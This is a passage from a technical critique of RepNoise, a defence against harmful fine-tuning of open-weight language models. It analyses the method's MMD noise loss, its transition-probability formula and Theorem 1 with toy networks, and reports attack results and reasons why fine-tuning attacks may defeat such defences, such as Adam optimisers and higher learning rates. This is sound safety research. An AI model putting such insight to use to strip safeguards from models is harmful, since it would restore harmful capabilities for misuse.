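The implementation avoids the infinity by using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead of KL divergence. Rosati and colleagues give other reasons for the change: they have only samples of the harmful activations, not their true distribution, and KL divergence is not a true distance.

MMD starts from a kernel, k(a,b), a function that scores how similar two vectors are. The Gaussian kernel gives 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If Z and Z′ are activations on two different harmful texts, and N and N′ are two draws of noise, then

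MMD² = average k(Z,Z′) + average k(N,N′) − 2 × average k(Z,N)

*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the finite-sample version, which takes these averages over pairs in the two batches. If both batches come from the same distribution, members of one batch are on average as similar to members of the other as they are to each other, and the expression comes to zero. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) explains that with a Gaussian kernel, MMD is a true distance between distributions, so it is zero only when they match. RepNoise uses several Gaussian kernels together, which usually means kernels of different widths.

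None of the three averages depends on which text produced which activations, so shuffling the activations among the harmful texts leaves the MMD unchanged. MMD therefore compares the overall distribution, p(z), with noise, whereas the argument about information requires a separate comparison for each input. In the equation above, matching p(z) to r(z) makes the last term zero but does not constrain I(X;Z).

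Researchers who build autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a code and then reconstruct it, have made the same switch for the opposite purpose. The standard variational autoencoder penalises the average KL divergence for each input, which worsens reconstruction by making the codes of different images overlap. In *Wasserstein Auto-Encoders*, Tolstikhin, Bousquet and colleagues (2017) matched only the overall distribution of codes, in one version with MMD, so that the codes of different images could stay far apart. They write that their method and its relatives "simply drop the mutual information term" from the penalty, and point out that this allows deterministic encoders. *On the Latent Space of Wasserstein Auto-Encoders* (2018) describes the variational autoencoder's penalty as constraining every input point separately, and the Wasserstein autoencoder's as controlling the shape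 of the whole encoded dataset.

The comparison with RepNoise is limited because an autoencoder also trains on reconstruction, which rewards keeping the codes apart, and RepNoise has no such term for harmful text. But to lower I(X;Z), RepNoise needed the term that Tolstikhin and colleagues dropped.

### 1,024 prompts that look like noise

Suppose a layer outputs one number for each of 1,024 equally likely prompts. We put the prompts in any order and divide a standard Gaussian into 1,024 slices of equal probability. The first prompt gets the value in the middle of the first slice (by probability), the second prompt gets the value in the middle of the second, and so on. The values run from about −3.3 to 3.3, and their histogram looks like a bell curve.

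Each prompt always maps to its own unique value of Z. Z therefore determines the prompt, so I(X;Z) is log₂(1,024) = 10 bits, its maximum. Z is also sufficient for Y, so I(Z;Y) equals I(X;Y).

The table compares this network with two others. It uses a single Gaussian kernel of width 1.

| What the network does | MMD from noise | Average KL(p(z\|x) ‖ N(0,1)) | I(X;Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives each prompt its own fixed place on the bell curve | about 0.002 at most | infinite | 10 bits |
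| Sends every prompt to 0 | 0.40 | infinite | 0 bits |
| Ignores the prompt and draws fresh noise | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

The average KL divergence and the MMD agree on the last network, the only random one. The MMD puts the two deterministic networks in the wrong order, since it is almost zero for the network that keeps everything and large for the one that keeps nothing.

This holds for any deterministic network, because it can produce a spread of values only by giving different inputs different values. The more closely its outputs match a bell curve, the more its inputs must differ from one another in Z. The MMD formula shows this too. Its first average is the similarity between activations on different harmful texts, and training lowers the loss partly by lowering that similarity, which pushes the texts apart. If the random part of each Z has variance 1, the stated loss, the KL divergence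 from N(0,I), is proportional to the squared length of that Z's centre, so it would instead pull every harmful text to the same point.

The example also works in as many dimensions as a language model has. If we draw one random vector for each prompt and always use the same one for that prompt, the vectors together are a sample of noise, and each one also identifies its prompt.

Some methods rely on this combination. *Efficient Distribution Matching of Representations via Noise-Injected Deep InfoMax* (Butakov, Semenenko et al., 2024) matches representations to a chosen distribution while maximising their mutual information with the input. *LeJEPA* (2025), a method for learning representations without labels, pushes the overall distribution of embeddings towards N(0,I), partly to stop them all collapsing to one value and partly because the paper proves that this shape minimises prediction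 risk over a broad range of later tasks. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) disputes the second reason, arguing that the proof covers only the worst case over all tasks. Neither paper treats a noise-like distribution as a sign that the features have lost their content. *Var-JEPA* (Gögl and Yau, 2026) makes the same distinction between its own penalty, which acts on each input, and LeJEPA's, which acts on the distribution as a whole.

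A reader asked online what the symbol I meant in the RepNoise paper. Rosati replied that it is mutual information, an abstract quantity used to show that the method minimises the transition probability, and that the experiments measure it only indirectly, through MMD or the size of the gradients. This describes the paper fairly, but MMD is not a valid proxy for I(X;Z) on a deterministic network, because MMD can be close to zero when I(X;Z) is at its maximum.

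### What the matching may still destroy

The 1,024-prompt network is an example of what the noise loss permits, and training may produce something quite different. Suppose the correct answer is "heat" for half the prompts and "mix" for the other half. If the "heat" prompts all lie below zero and the "mix" prompts above, a later layer can find the answer with a single threshold. If the prompts lie in random order, the answer switches around 512 times along the line, and a decoder has to learn nearly every switch. Z holds 10 bits and the MMD is the same in both cases, but the second network would presumably be much harder for an attacker to retrain.

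There are reasons to think that RepNoise pushes towards the disordered kind. The ascent loss penalises any layer whose output the language-model head can turn into the harmful answer, so it discourages orderly arrangements that suit the head. The noise loss also adds disorder, because the main defence goes through its data once, a few questions at a time, with fresh noise at each step. Each harmful answer is therefore pulled only once towards a handful of random vectors, and the pulls have little chance to average out. This training seems unlikely to make the representations of prompts follow a bell curve closely, but it could well break up the clusters and shared directions that a decoder relies on, even though no two texts ever get the same representation.

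The outcome is hard to predict because the space is so large. In the small Llama 2 model, each layer has 4,096 activations per token, or 409,600 for a 100-token answer. Two independent noise vectors with 4,096 coordinates lie about 90 units apart, and their similarity under a kernel of width 1 would be practically zero. The comparison is informative only if some of the kernels are about as wide as those distances. Even then, a few answers are a tiny sample for judging a distribution in so many dimensions. Tolstikhin and colleagues expected MMD to do well here because it has a good record of matching high-dimensional Gaussians. But the critique of LeJEPA found that LeJEPA's penalty, a different batch statistic with the same target, could be small while the embeddings were far from an isotropic Gaussian, which spreads equally in all directions.

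Rosati and colleagues say this size makes RepNoise sensitive to its settings. They suggest projecting the activations onto the few directions that matter most and noising only those. That might make training steadier, but a loss based on MMD would still compare whole batches.

They do offer some direct evidence of lost structure. They plotted the last layer's activations on 100 harmful and 100 harmless samples along the two directions of greatest variation. After RepNoise, the harmful samples were far less spread out than in the other models, and the authors found no meaningful structure among them. This could mean that the defence broke up the clusters, but it could also mean that the activations merely shrank, or that their variation moved into the thousands of directions that the plot leaves out. In either of those last two cases, each text's activations could still be distinct from the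 others'.

In their conference slides, Rosati and colleagues list among RepNoise's limitations that it does not optimally minimise the transition probability and that it requires empirical validation.

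## Fine-tuning modelled as a transition between tasks

The transition probability is the modelled chance that noisy gradient descent gets from one set of weights to another in a given time. A defender wants the probability of reaching harmful weights to be low. Rosati and colleagues take the formula from *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks* (2018), in which Achille, Mbeng and Soatto wanted to predict when a network trained on one task would adapt easily to another. The formula has two factors that almost entirely cancel on an ordinary descent, so neither alone determines how long relearning takes.

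### Training as a noisy path

Treat all the weights together as one point, w, and the loss U(w) as the height of a landscape at that point. Gradient descent moves the point downhill. Because it estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, it also wobbles. For very small steps, Achille and colleagues describe this motion as

dw/dt = −∇U(w) + √(2D) n(t)

U is the prediction error on the new task, plus a weight-decay penalty if the training uses one. Its gradient ∇U(w) points in the direction that increases U fastest, so the minus sign moves the weights toward lower U. The term n(t) is random noise, and D sets its strength. D is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so larger batches mean less noise.

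The 2018 paper omits the minus sign here, although its later formulas depend on it. Physicists use the same mathematics for molecules that change shape, and *Fluctuations in the Ensemble of Reaction Pathways* (Mazzola, a Beccara and colleagues, 2010) gives the correct sign.

The model treats gradient noise as Gaussian and equally strong in all directions, a simplification that Achille and colleagues acknowledge. The attacks in the RepNoise paper are further from the model because they use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients. Doubling every gradient therefore leaves the steps almost unchanged, which matters for an argument about gradient size.

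The model gives each path through the landscape a weight:

exp(−∫ [ |ẇ + ∇U|²/4D − ½∇²U ] dt)

Here ẇ is the velocity along the path. The squared term is zero if the path follows the downhill gradient and grows as the path deviates. The Laplacian, ∇²U, adds up the curvature of the loss in every direction, so it is positive at the bottom of a valley and negative on a hilltop. The papers call the Laplacian term the divergence term because −∇²U is the divergence of the downhill gradient.

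The chance of following any one path exactly is zero. *Geometric Methods for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that the weight instead compares the chance that the process stays inside a very narrow tube around the path with the chance that pure noise stays inside an equally narrow tube around its starting point.

### Static potential and reachability

Expanding the square gives |ẇ|² + |∇U|² + 2ẇ·∇U. The product ẇ·∇U is the rate at which the loss changes along the path. Added up over time, it comes to the final loss minus the starting loss, whatever the route. Moving that part to the front gives equation 10 of the 2018 paper:

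p(w_f, t_f | w₀, t₀) = exp(−[U(w_f) − U(w₀)]/2D) × ∫ exp(−(1/2D) ∫ [½|ẇ|² + V(w)] dt) dw(t)

where V(w) = ½|∇U|² − D∇²U

The left side is the probability density of being at weights w_f at time t_f, after starting from w₀ at time t₀. The inner integral runs over time, and the outer one sums over all paths between the two points. V is the effective potential. Achille and colleagues call the first factor the static potential, because it depends only on the endpoints, and the second factor reachability, because it is large only when likely paths exist.

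Fine-tuning normally ends at a lower loss than it started from, so U(w_f) − U(w₀) is negative and the static factor is greater than 1. Raising the starting loss makes the factor larger. With D = ½ and a final loss of zero, raising the starting loss from 1 to 3 multiplies the factor by e², or about 7.4. So this factor alone would make relearning more likely after a defence that raises the loss on harmful text.

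The sign has to be this way because the static factor is the only part of the formula that makes going downhill more likely than climbing back up. The reachability factor contains only the squared speed and V, so it is the same for a path and its reverse.

Larger gradients do lower the reachability factor. Rosati and colleagues take this to mean that paths with larger gradients are harder to travel, but the physics suggests a different interpretation. *Dominant Reaction Pathways in High Dimensional Systems* (Autieri, Faccioli and colleagues, 2008) shows that the effective potential measures the tendency to move away from a point. Where the forces are large, the system stays only briefly. A steep slope thus has a high V because training leaves it quickly, usually downhill, which is where the attacker wants to go.

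### How the two factors cancel

Without noise, the weights follow ẇ = −∇U. Then ½|ẇ|² + ½|∇U|² equals |∇U|², which is also the rate at which the loss falls. Its integral over time is therefore the total fall in loss, U(w₀) − U(w_f). The noiseless path contributes this much to the reachability factor:

exp(−[U(w₀) − U(w_f)]/2D) × exp(½∫∇²U dt)

The first part is the inverse of the static factor. Multiplying the two leaves only the curvature term, exp(½∫∇²U dt). The original path weight gives the same result more directly, because its squared term is zero on this path.

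A defence can therefore raise the starting loss enormously, and with it the static factor, while the reachability factor falls by almost the same proportion.

### One weight and a quadratic loss

Suppose the model has a single weight and the loss is U = ½kw², where k is the curvature. The gradient is kw. Without noise, the weight shrinks as w₀e^(−kt), so the time it takes to get from w₀ to a small value ε is

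(1/k) ln(w₀/ε)

The table uses ε = 0.01 and D = 0.0001. The last three columns give natural logarithms for the noiseless path.

| k | w₀ | Starting loss | Starting gradient | Time to reach 0.01 | Static factor (log) | Path's part of reachability (log) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.6 | 2,499.75 | −2,497.45 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 6.9 | 249,999.75 | −249,996.30 | 3.45 |
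| 10 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.46 | 24,997.50 | −24,995.20 | 2.30 |

Starting ten times farther away multiplies the loss by a hundred but the time by only 1.5. Making the landscape ten times as steep multiplies both the loss and the gradient by ten, and training gets there in a tenth of the time. The second and third rows have the same starting gradient, yet one takes fifteen times as long as the other. (Time here means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. A steeper loss can also force the attacker to use a lower learning rate, which would use up some or all of the gain.)

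A higher starting loss can still lower the overall transition probability at a fixed time. In this example, the weight at time t follows a Gaussian with mean w₀e^(−kt) and variance (D/k)(1 − e^(−2kt)). With k = 1, a weight that starts at 1 has a mean exactly at the target by time 4.6. A weight that starts at 10 has a mean of 0.1 at that time, nine standard deviations from the target, and its probability density at the target is lower by a factor of about e⁴⁰. But the two densities are about the same by time 6.9, so the large difference in probability amounts to a delay of 2.3 units of time.

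*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) finds the same logarithm when training takes separate steps. In the paper's example, each step with learning rate γ multiplies a quadratic loss by (1 − γ)². With γ = 0.1, an attacker needs about 22 more steps if the starting loss is a hundred times higher. The paper also proves a logarithmic upper limit on the number of steps for other smooth losses, provided the squared gradient never becomes too small relative to the remaining loss.

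That condition can fail with cross-entropy. Consider a model that chooses between two words, with a loss of ln(1 + e^(−w)). When w is very negative, the model is confidently wrong, and the slope stays close to 1 in magnitude however high the loss. Getting to w = 0, where the words are equally likely, takes about 11 units of time from a loss of 10 and about 1,001 from a loss of 1,000. A higher starting loss therefore delays the attacker almost proportionally, even though the gradient hardly grows. How much a defender gains by raising the loss depends on the shape of the loss landscape along the attacker's path.

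### What RepNoise leaves out

Rosati and colleagues simplify the formula to

p(θ*, t* | θ₀, 0) ≈ exp(−[L(θ*) − L(θ₀)]) × ∫ exp(−∫∇L(θ_t) dt) dθ(t)

In equation 2 of the RepNoise paper, θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, θ₀ for the released weights and θ* for weights that minimise the loss on harmful text. The equation omits the noise constants, the squared terms and the divergence.

They argue that removing the noise constants only makes the transition look more likely, so weights that minimise the simplified probability also minimise the original. This doesn't follow, because two functions can have different minima even if one is always larger than the other. In the full formula, D also divides the loss and gradient terms but not the curvature term, so removing it changes how much curvature matters relative to the other two.

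The paper drops the squares for readability. This leaves the gradient in the exponent, but the gradient is a vector and an exponent must be a single number. The natural repair is to use the gradient's length. On the noiseless path, that length equals the speed, so its integral is the distance the weights travel, which no longer cancels the fall in loss.

For the noiseless paths in the table, the repaired formula gives a weight of about 0.6 for the first row, e⁴⁰ for the second and 55 for the third. By this measure, the second starting point is by far the easiest to leave, although it is the slowest of the three. Raising the loss a hundredfold increased the supposed transition probability, but the defence requires it to decrease.

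The third omission, setting the divergence to zero, may be the most serious. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that the divergence "might play a major role in the transition probability", but leave it to future work because a loss that controlled it would need information about curvature. In the original formula, however, the divergence is the only term that remains on the noiseless path. Autieri and colleagues likewise warn that methods without the Laplacian fail to identify the most likely paths correctly.

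RepNoise's Theorem 1 is about this simplified probability. Even the full formula gives the density at only one chosen set of weights, but an attacker can succeed by reaching any of a vast number of harmful sets.

### What the 2018 paper tested

Achille and colleagues tested a further approximation that ignores the reachability factor. It predicts that the expected training time depends exponentially on the difference in complexity between the two tasks, divided by D. Complexity here combines the loss with the amount of information the weights must hold.

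The researchers trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset after replacing some of the labels with random ones. A network has to memorise random labels, so each one adds complexity. Training time rose with the number of random labels and followed the predicted curve, though the researchers had fitted D and other constants to the same data. Training time also changed as predicted when they changed the batch size, and therefore D.

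Another experiment compared the time it took to fine-tune a ResNet-18 network from one image dataset to another with the estimated distance between the tasks. The two broadly agreed. Moving from a complex task to a simpler related one was generally easier than the reverse. For example, CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of photographs, was a good starting point for CIFAR-10, while the handwritten digits of MNIST were a poor one for CIFAR-100.

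These results support the idea that more complex tasks take longer to learn, but they provide little support for how RepNoise uses the model. Every experiment used image classifiers, and none deliberately raised the starting loss to see whether training slowed down. Taken literally, the approximation predicts that raising the starting loss, with everything else unchanged, would instead shorten the expected training time.

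### Distance measured by information in the weights

The distance between tasks in these experiments does come from information theory, but it measures information in the weights. To define it, Achille and colleagues replace the exact trained weights with a distribution Q, which allows each weight some imprecision. They compare Q with a reference distribution P, chosen before seeing the data, and define the complexity of a dataset as the lowest achievable value of

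average loss under Q + β × KL(Q ‖ P)

The KL term is the information in the weights, roughly the number of bits needed to specify them as precisely as the task requires. A weight needs many bits if a tiny change to it would ruin the model's predictions, and hardly any if it could take any value without affecting the loss. The weights therefore hold more information when the loss has higher curvature, meaning that it rises more sharply around the solution.

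The distance from task A to task B is the complexity of the two datasets combined minus the complexity of A's dataset alone. It estimates how much more a network that has learned A has to learn for B, so it can differ from the distance from B to A.

The 2018 paper connects this distance to the static factor by setting β in proportion to the strength of weight decay. RepNoise's test attacks used no weight decay, so this rule sets β to zero for them and removes the information term.

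Even a short distance does not guarantee an easy transition. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning Part II* (Okanohara, 2026) gives a minimal example in which a learner has two weights but can change only the first. Starting from (0,0), it can reach (1,0) but never (0,1), although the two targets are equally far away and their losses have the same curvature. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (Achille, Paolini et al., 2019) cites a real network that, after training on slightly blurred images, could not be fine-tuned to solve the same task with sharp ones. Achille and colleagues conclude that the distance gives only a lower bound on the difficulty of fine-tuning.

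The blurred-image result is encouraging for a defender because it shows that earlier training can make it hard for a network to learn even a very similar task. The paper attributes this failure to the route through weight space, not to missing information in the activations, and relates it to changes in curvature during the earlier training.

In 2019, Achille and colleagues also warned against confusing information in the weights with information in the activations. With a suitable choice of P, their measure of information in the weights becomes, on average, the mutual information between the weights and the training dataset. RepNoise aims to lower I(X;Z), the information in the activations. An inequality from Achille and Soatto's earlier work relates the two kinds of information, but the transition probability contains no term for I(X;Z). Rosati and colleagues therefore have to connect I(X;Z)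 to the transition probability themselves, in the proof of Theorem 1.

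## The proof that low mutual information slows relearning

Theorem 1 of the RepNoise paper concerns released weights θ₀ and weights θ* that minimise the loss on a harmful dataset. According to Rosati and colleagues, the θ₀ with the lowest transition probability to θ* are the ones that minimise I(X;Z), the information that the activations carry about the harmful inputs. If this were true, a defender would only need to minimise I(X;Z) before release, and would not have to predict anything about the attacker's training run.

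The theorem is false, and a network with two weights is enough to refute it. The proof is still worth going through, because its premises fail for different reasons and one of them is partly true. In the appendix, Rosati and colleagues rely on five:

1. Raising the loss on harmful text lowers I(Z;Y).
2. Raising the loss makes the gradients larger.
3. A higher starting loss and larger gradients make the transition less likely.
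4. Weights that minimise I(X;Z) also minimise I(X;Y), and therefore I(Z;Y).
5. Weights that minimise I(Z;Y) have a high loss.

The conclusion needs the last four premises, which lead from little information in the activations to a high loss, then to large gradients and an unlikely transition. In their NeurIPS slides, Rosati and colleagues shorten this to two steps: less information about the input means a greater distance in loss, and also larger gradients during training. Premise 1 goes in the opposite direction, from loss to information. Rosati and colleagues use it to justify the ascent loss and to support premises 2 and 5.

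### Does raising the loss remove information?

The theorem behind premise 1 comes from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*. They wanted to stop people from using an image classifier on kinds of images that its owner had not authorised. Their training method keeps the error low on one set of images and raises it on another. A network trained the ordinary way on MNIST-M (handwritten digits on varied backgrounds) classified 97.0 per cent of plain MNIST digits correctly. With their method, it classified 11.7 per cent correctly, about the same as guessing.

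Their theorem is that I(Z;Y) decreases if the KL divergence between the predicted and true labels increases. They assume that the images divide evenly among the labels, and in the proof they also assume that the predictions stay roughly even. The RepNoise appendix restates the theorem without either condition. Tokens in text are very unevenly distributed, since a few words and punctuation marks make up much of it. The predictions don't have to stay even either, because a model can raise its loss by giving nearly all the probability to the same token at every position.

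A more basic problem is the order of the variables. The proof treats Z → Ŷ → Y as a Markov chain, as if the true label depended on the network only through its prediction. The data processing inequality then gives I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Ŷ;Y), so making the predictions less informative would force information out of Z. But the label comes with the image, before the network has computed anything. The actual chain is Y → X → Z → Ŷ, which gives

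I(Ŷ;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y)

A model can therefore predict badly however much information Z contains. Wang and colleagues order the chain correctly in the preceding proof, with the label first and the representation last. The reversed chain holds only if the prediction contains all the information Z has about the label. This condition fails when a defence damages the decoder and leaves the encoder alone.

Even I(Ŷ;Y) doesn't always fall as the loss rises. With two equally common words, a model that is always right has 1 bit of mutual information, and one that guesses at random has none. A model that is always wrong has 1 bit again, because anyone who knows it is always wrong can reverse its answers. With ten digits, an always-wrong classifier whose errors are spread evenly has only 0.15 bits, but one that reads every digit as the next one up has all 3.3. The published proof has a sign error here. Wang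 and colleagues give I(Ŷ;Y) a negative derivative with respect to the probability of a match, which would make the information rise as matches become rarer, but they conclude that it falls.

They don't rely on the theorem in practice, though. They warn that raising the error might change only the classifier at the top of the network and have little effect on the features below it, so fine-tuning on a few labelled examples could easily restore performance. To address this, they added a term that increases the distance, measured by MMD, between the representations of the two sets of images. RepNoise takes its Gaussian-kernel MMD from this paper, but uses it to pull harmful activations towards noise.

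Rosati and colleagues found the same problem in language models, where raising the prediction error left the activations able to predict harmful text. They suggest this happened because I(Z;Y) was low while I(X;Z) was still high. That can't be right, because if I(Z;Y) were low, no decoder could predict the harmful text much better with Z than without it. The simpler explanation is that raising the prediction error never lowered I(Z;Y) very much, so premise 1 failed in their experiment.

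The RepNoise appendix also switches the order of the KL divergence when it connects Wang's loss to cross-entropy. The theorem uses KL(Ŷ‖Y), with the prediction first, but the appendix's proof that KL divergence equals cross-entropy puts the true token first. In the theorem's order, the divergence is infinite unless the model gives the true token a probability of 1. This is probably only loose notation, and the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it.

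### Does a higher loss mean larger gradients?

For premise 2, Rosati and colleagues write that "by theorem 2", increasing the cross-entropy increases the size of the gradient. Theorem 2 is their restatement of Wang's theorem, which relates loss to information and does not involve gradients.

The claim is true in some landscapes, such as a quadratic bowl. For a language model, the easiest place to check it is the head, the matrix that turns the last activations z into next-token probabilities q. Write y for the true token as a vector with a single 1 in it. For one token, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the head is

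(q − y)zᵀ

and its length is |q − y| × |z|. However high the loss, |q − y| never exceeds √2, because q and y are both lists of probabilities. Llama models also rescale the activations just before the head, so |z| has little room to grow. Once the model is confidently wrong, raising the loss further hardly changes the head's gradient, as in the earlier example of a choice between two words.

Gradients in earlier layers can still grow, but how much depends on the weights between those layers and the output. If those weights are small, the gradient can be tiny even when the loss is high. Zloczower and colleagues describe RepNoise as aiming for a harmful gradient with no usable signal, which is close to the opposite of what the proof requires.

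As for premise 3, raising the starting loss increases the static factor in the transition probability, but on an ordinary descent the reachability factor falls by almost the same proportion. The experiments don't support the premise either. Rosati and colleagues tested plain gradient ascent, a defence that only raises the loss on harmful text. After attacks with 10,000 samples, the harmfulness score was between 0.74 and 0.77, against 0.72 to 0.74 for the undefended model. Gradient ascent helped a little against weaker attacks. With 1,000 samples and the lowest learning rate, the score was 0.38 instead of 0.47.

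### One letter for two variables

Premise 4 depends on what Y stands for, and the appendix uses Y for both the model's output and the reference text. The proof treats the two as one variable throughout. The table shows whether three of the proof's steps hold under each meaning of Y.

| Step | Y as the model's own text (properly Ŷ) | Y as the response in the data |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z) | True | False in general |
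| Weights that minimise I(X;Y) also minimise I(Z;Y) | True for a deterministic network, where the two are equal | False, because I(X;Y) is the same for all weights, so any weights minimise it |
| Raising the loss lowers I(Z;Y) | False, because a model can give each prompt its own wrong answer | Wang and colleagues' claim, which their proof doesn't establish |

If we read Y as Ŷ throughout, the first two steps are true, but the result does little to help a defender, because a model that always gives the same refusal already has I(X;Ŷ) = 0 and may still be easy to retrain.

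Keeping Y as the response in the data and using the correct inequality, I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z), would repair the proof only if I(X;Z) reached zero. Otherwise, the inequality only sets an upper bound on I(Z;Y), and reducing I(X;Z) need not reduce I(Z;Y).

Reducing the information a representation carries about the prompt, I(X;Z), can even increase the information it carries about the harmful answer, I(Z;Y). In the first toy dataset, prompt a always goes with "heat", d always goes with "mix", and b and c go with either. A network that groups a with d and b with c has I(X;Z) = 1 bit and I(Z;Y) = 0. A network that only separates a from the other three has a lower I(X;Z) of 0.81 bits but a higher I(Z;Y) of 0.31 bits.

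Something like this may have happened in RepNoise. Rosati and colleagues tried the defence with the noise loss but without the ascent loss, then attacked the resulting model. The scores below measure harmfulness after the attack.

| Defence | 1,000 samples, learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 samples, 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 samples, 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Noise loss without ascent loss | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
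| Ascent loss without noise loss | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Both | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Against the weakest attack, a model defended by noising alone was much easier to corrupt than an undefended one. Rosati and colleagues suggest that noising may have made the representations more minimal, removing irrelevant information about the input and making the harmful task easier to learn. If they are right, lowering I(X;Z) helped the attacker, which is the opposite of what Theorem 1 predicts. However, the experiment doesn't reliably test the theorem, because the noise loss as implemented can fall without I(X;Z) falling.

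### From little information to a high loss

Premise 5 is the one that is partly true. Rosati and colleagues assume it rather than prove it. (They write that minimising I(Z;Y) also "minimizes" the cross-entropy, but the rest of their sentence only makes sense if they meant "maximises".) Proving that a higher loss means less information would not have established the premise, since the converse of a true statement may be false. But a version of it follows directly from the fact that the loss is at least H(Y) − I(Z;Y). If Z carries no information about the harmful response, the loss is at least H(Y).

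This is weaker than the proof requires. H(Y) is only the loss of a model that ignores the prompt and guesses according to how common each response is. A model that has all the information but misuses it can do far worse. In the cleaner toy dataset, where each prompt determines its word, the best network with no information has a loss of 1 bit. A network that keeps all the information but gives the right word a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of about 10 bits.

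Even if a high loss did protect a model, the weights that minimise I(X;Z) would not be the best protected, because minimising the information does not maximise the loss. Many settings of the weights bring I(X;Z) to its minimum of zero, but none maximises cross-entropy, which has no upper limit.

### A network with two weights

Suppose the input x is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the target y is x itself. The network multiplies x by an encoder weight b to get Z = bx, then multiplies Z by a decoder weight a:

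ŷ = a·b·x

Using half the squared error as the loss, we get

U = ½(1 − ab)²

∂U/∂a = −(1 − ab)b

∂U/∂b = −(1 − ab)a

The network has learned the task when ab = 1. Z distinguishes the two inputs unless b = 0, so I(X;Z) is 0 bits if b = 0 and 1 bit otherwise. Since y = x, I(Z;Y) equals I(X;Z).

The table compares five starting points. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, assuming very small steps and no noise. "Halfway" means ab = 0.5.

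| a | b | I(X;Z) in bits | Loss | ∂U/∂a | ∂U/∂b | Time to halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.001 | −0.001 | 6.9 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.001 | 7.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | never |

At a = 1 and b = 0, Z carries no information, yet the network gets halfway in 0.60 units of time. Getting halfway takes more than eleven times as long from a = b = 0.001, where Z carries all the information. With a learning rate of 0.1, that is 6 steps from the first starting point and more than 70 from the second. The gap narrows towards the end of training, and reaching ab = 0.99 takes 2.6 units from the first starting point and 9.2 from the second.

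This happens because the gradient for the encoder weight b is proportional to the decoder weight a, and vice versa. With a = 1, the encoder immediately gets a strong gradient. After one step at a learning rate of 0.1, b is 0.1 and Z has all the missing information back, so it identifies the input perfectly. When both weights are small, both gradients are small, so learning is slow even though Z is missing no information.

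Theorem 1 implies that no starting point should be harder to leave than one with b = 0, since all of those minimise I(X;Z). But they include one of the two fastest starts in the table as well as the two slowest. Their five losses are practically identical, while their gradients range in length from 0 to 1, which is a problem for premise 2. Among these starts, a larger gradient means faster learning.

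The theorem concerns one particular endpoint θ*, which someone might raise in its defense. Training from a = 1 and b = 0 ends near a = 1.27 and b = 0.79, whereas training from equal weights ends at a = b = 1. If θ* is the point where both weights are 1, the transition from the first start is improbable. But both networks give exactly the same outputs, so the attacker would have no reason to mind which one training reaches.

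Rosati and colleagues say on their slides that RepNoise is not an optimal minimiser of the transition probability, but the two-weight network shows that reaching the minimum of I(X;Z) would not have been enough. They also acknowledge "still very limited understanding of training dynamics". This second limitation fits the example better, because the fast and slow starts differ in how the encoder and decoder weights affect each other during training.

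### What has to be rebuilt

A weaker claim still holds. If a layer's activations are the same for every harmful prompt, an attacker who retrains only the later layers cannot get the loss below H(Y), the entropy of the harmful response. More generally, to reach a loss of ℓ, the attacker needs activations that carry at least H(Y) − ℓ bits about the harmful response. If the activations start with less than that, the attacker has to change the encoder to supply the rest.

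This rules out some cheap attacks, but it puts no lower limit on the number of steps. Rebuilding could be slow under several conditions.

One reason relearning can be slow is that the signal reaching the encoder is weak, as it is when both weights are 0.001. The delay grows sharply with depth. With three weights in a row instead of two, all starting at 0.001, getting halfway takes about 1,000 units of time instead of 6.9. A defence that weakened every layer along the route could therefore delay relearning for a long time, but because of the small weights rather than a lack of information, since Z would still identify the input at every layer.

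The Adam optimiser, which Rosati and colleagues used for their attacks, can remove most of that delay. As a rough approximation, suppose that every weight moves by 0.001 per step in the direction that lowers the loss, however small its gradient. Starting from a = 1 and b = 0, the network gets halfway in about 370 steps. Starting from two weights of 0.001 takes about 710 steps, and starting from three takes about 790. The elevenfold gap between the first two cases shrinks to less than twofold, and the extra layer adds only about 80 steps.

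Rebuilding could also be slow if the encoder has to learn many unrelated things. In the two-weight network, learning a single number restores everything. A defence that scattered the harmful prompts in random order, as in the earlier example with 1,024 prompts, would presumably leave the attacker far more to learn, since examples from one group of prompts would help little in learning the next.

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues later asked what a defender could change before release to make gradient descent need more steps. One option is to leave the model in a bad local minimum, but such minima are rare in deep networks, hard to find, and possible to escape with noisy training. Another is to move the released weights far from the harmful ones. They regard this as unpromising because pre-trained weights already lie close to good solutions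 for most tasks, and because gradient ascent methods meant to increase the distance have not worked. The remaining option is to raise the curvature of the loss, which forces the attacker to take smaller steps. Mutual information does not appear in any of the training-time bounds they use.

They also point out that flattening the landscape is unlikely to work, because an attacker can respond with a higher learning rate. The same applies to the slow start at a = b = 0.001, where the landscape is nearly flat, so an attacker could safely begin with much larger steps.

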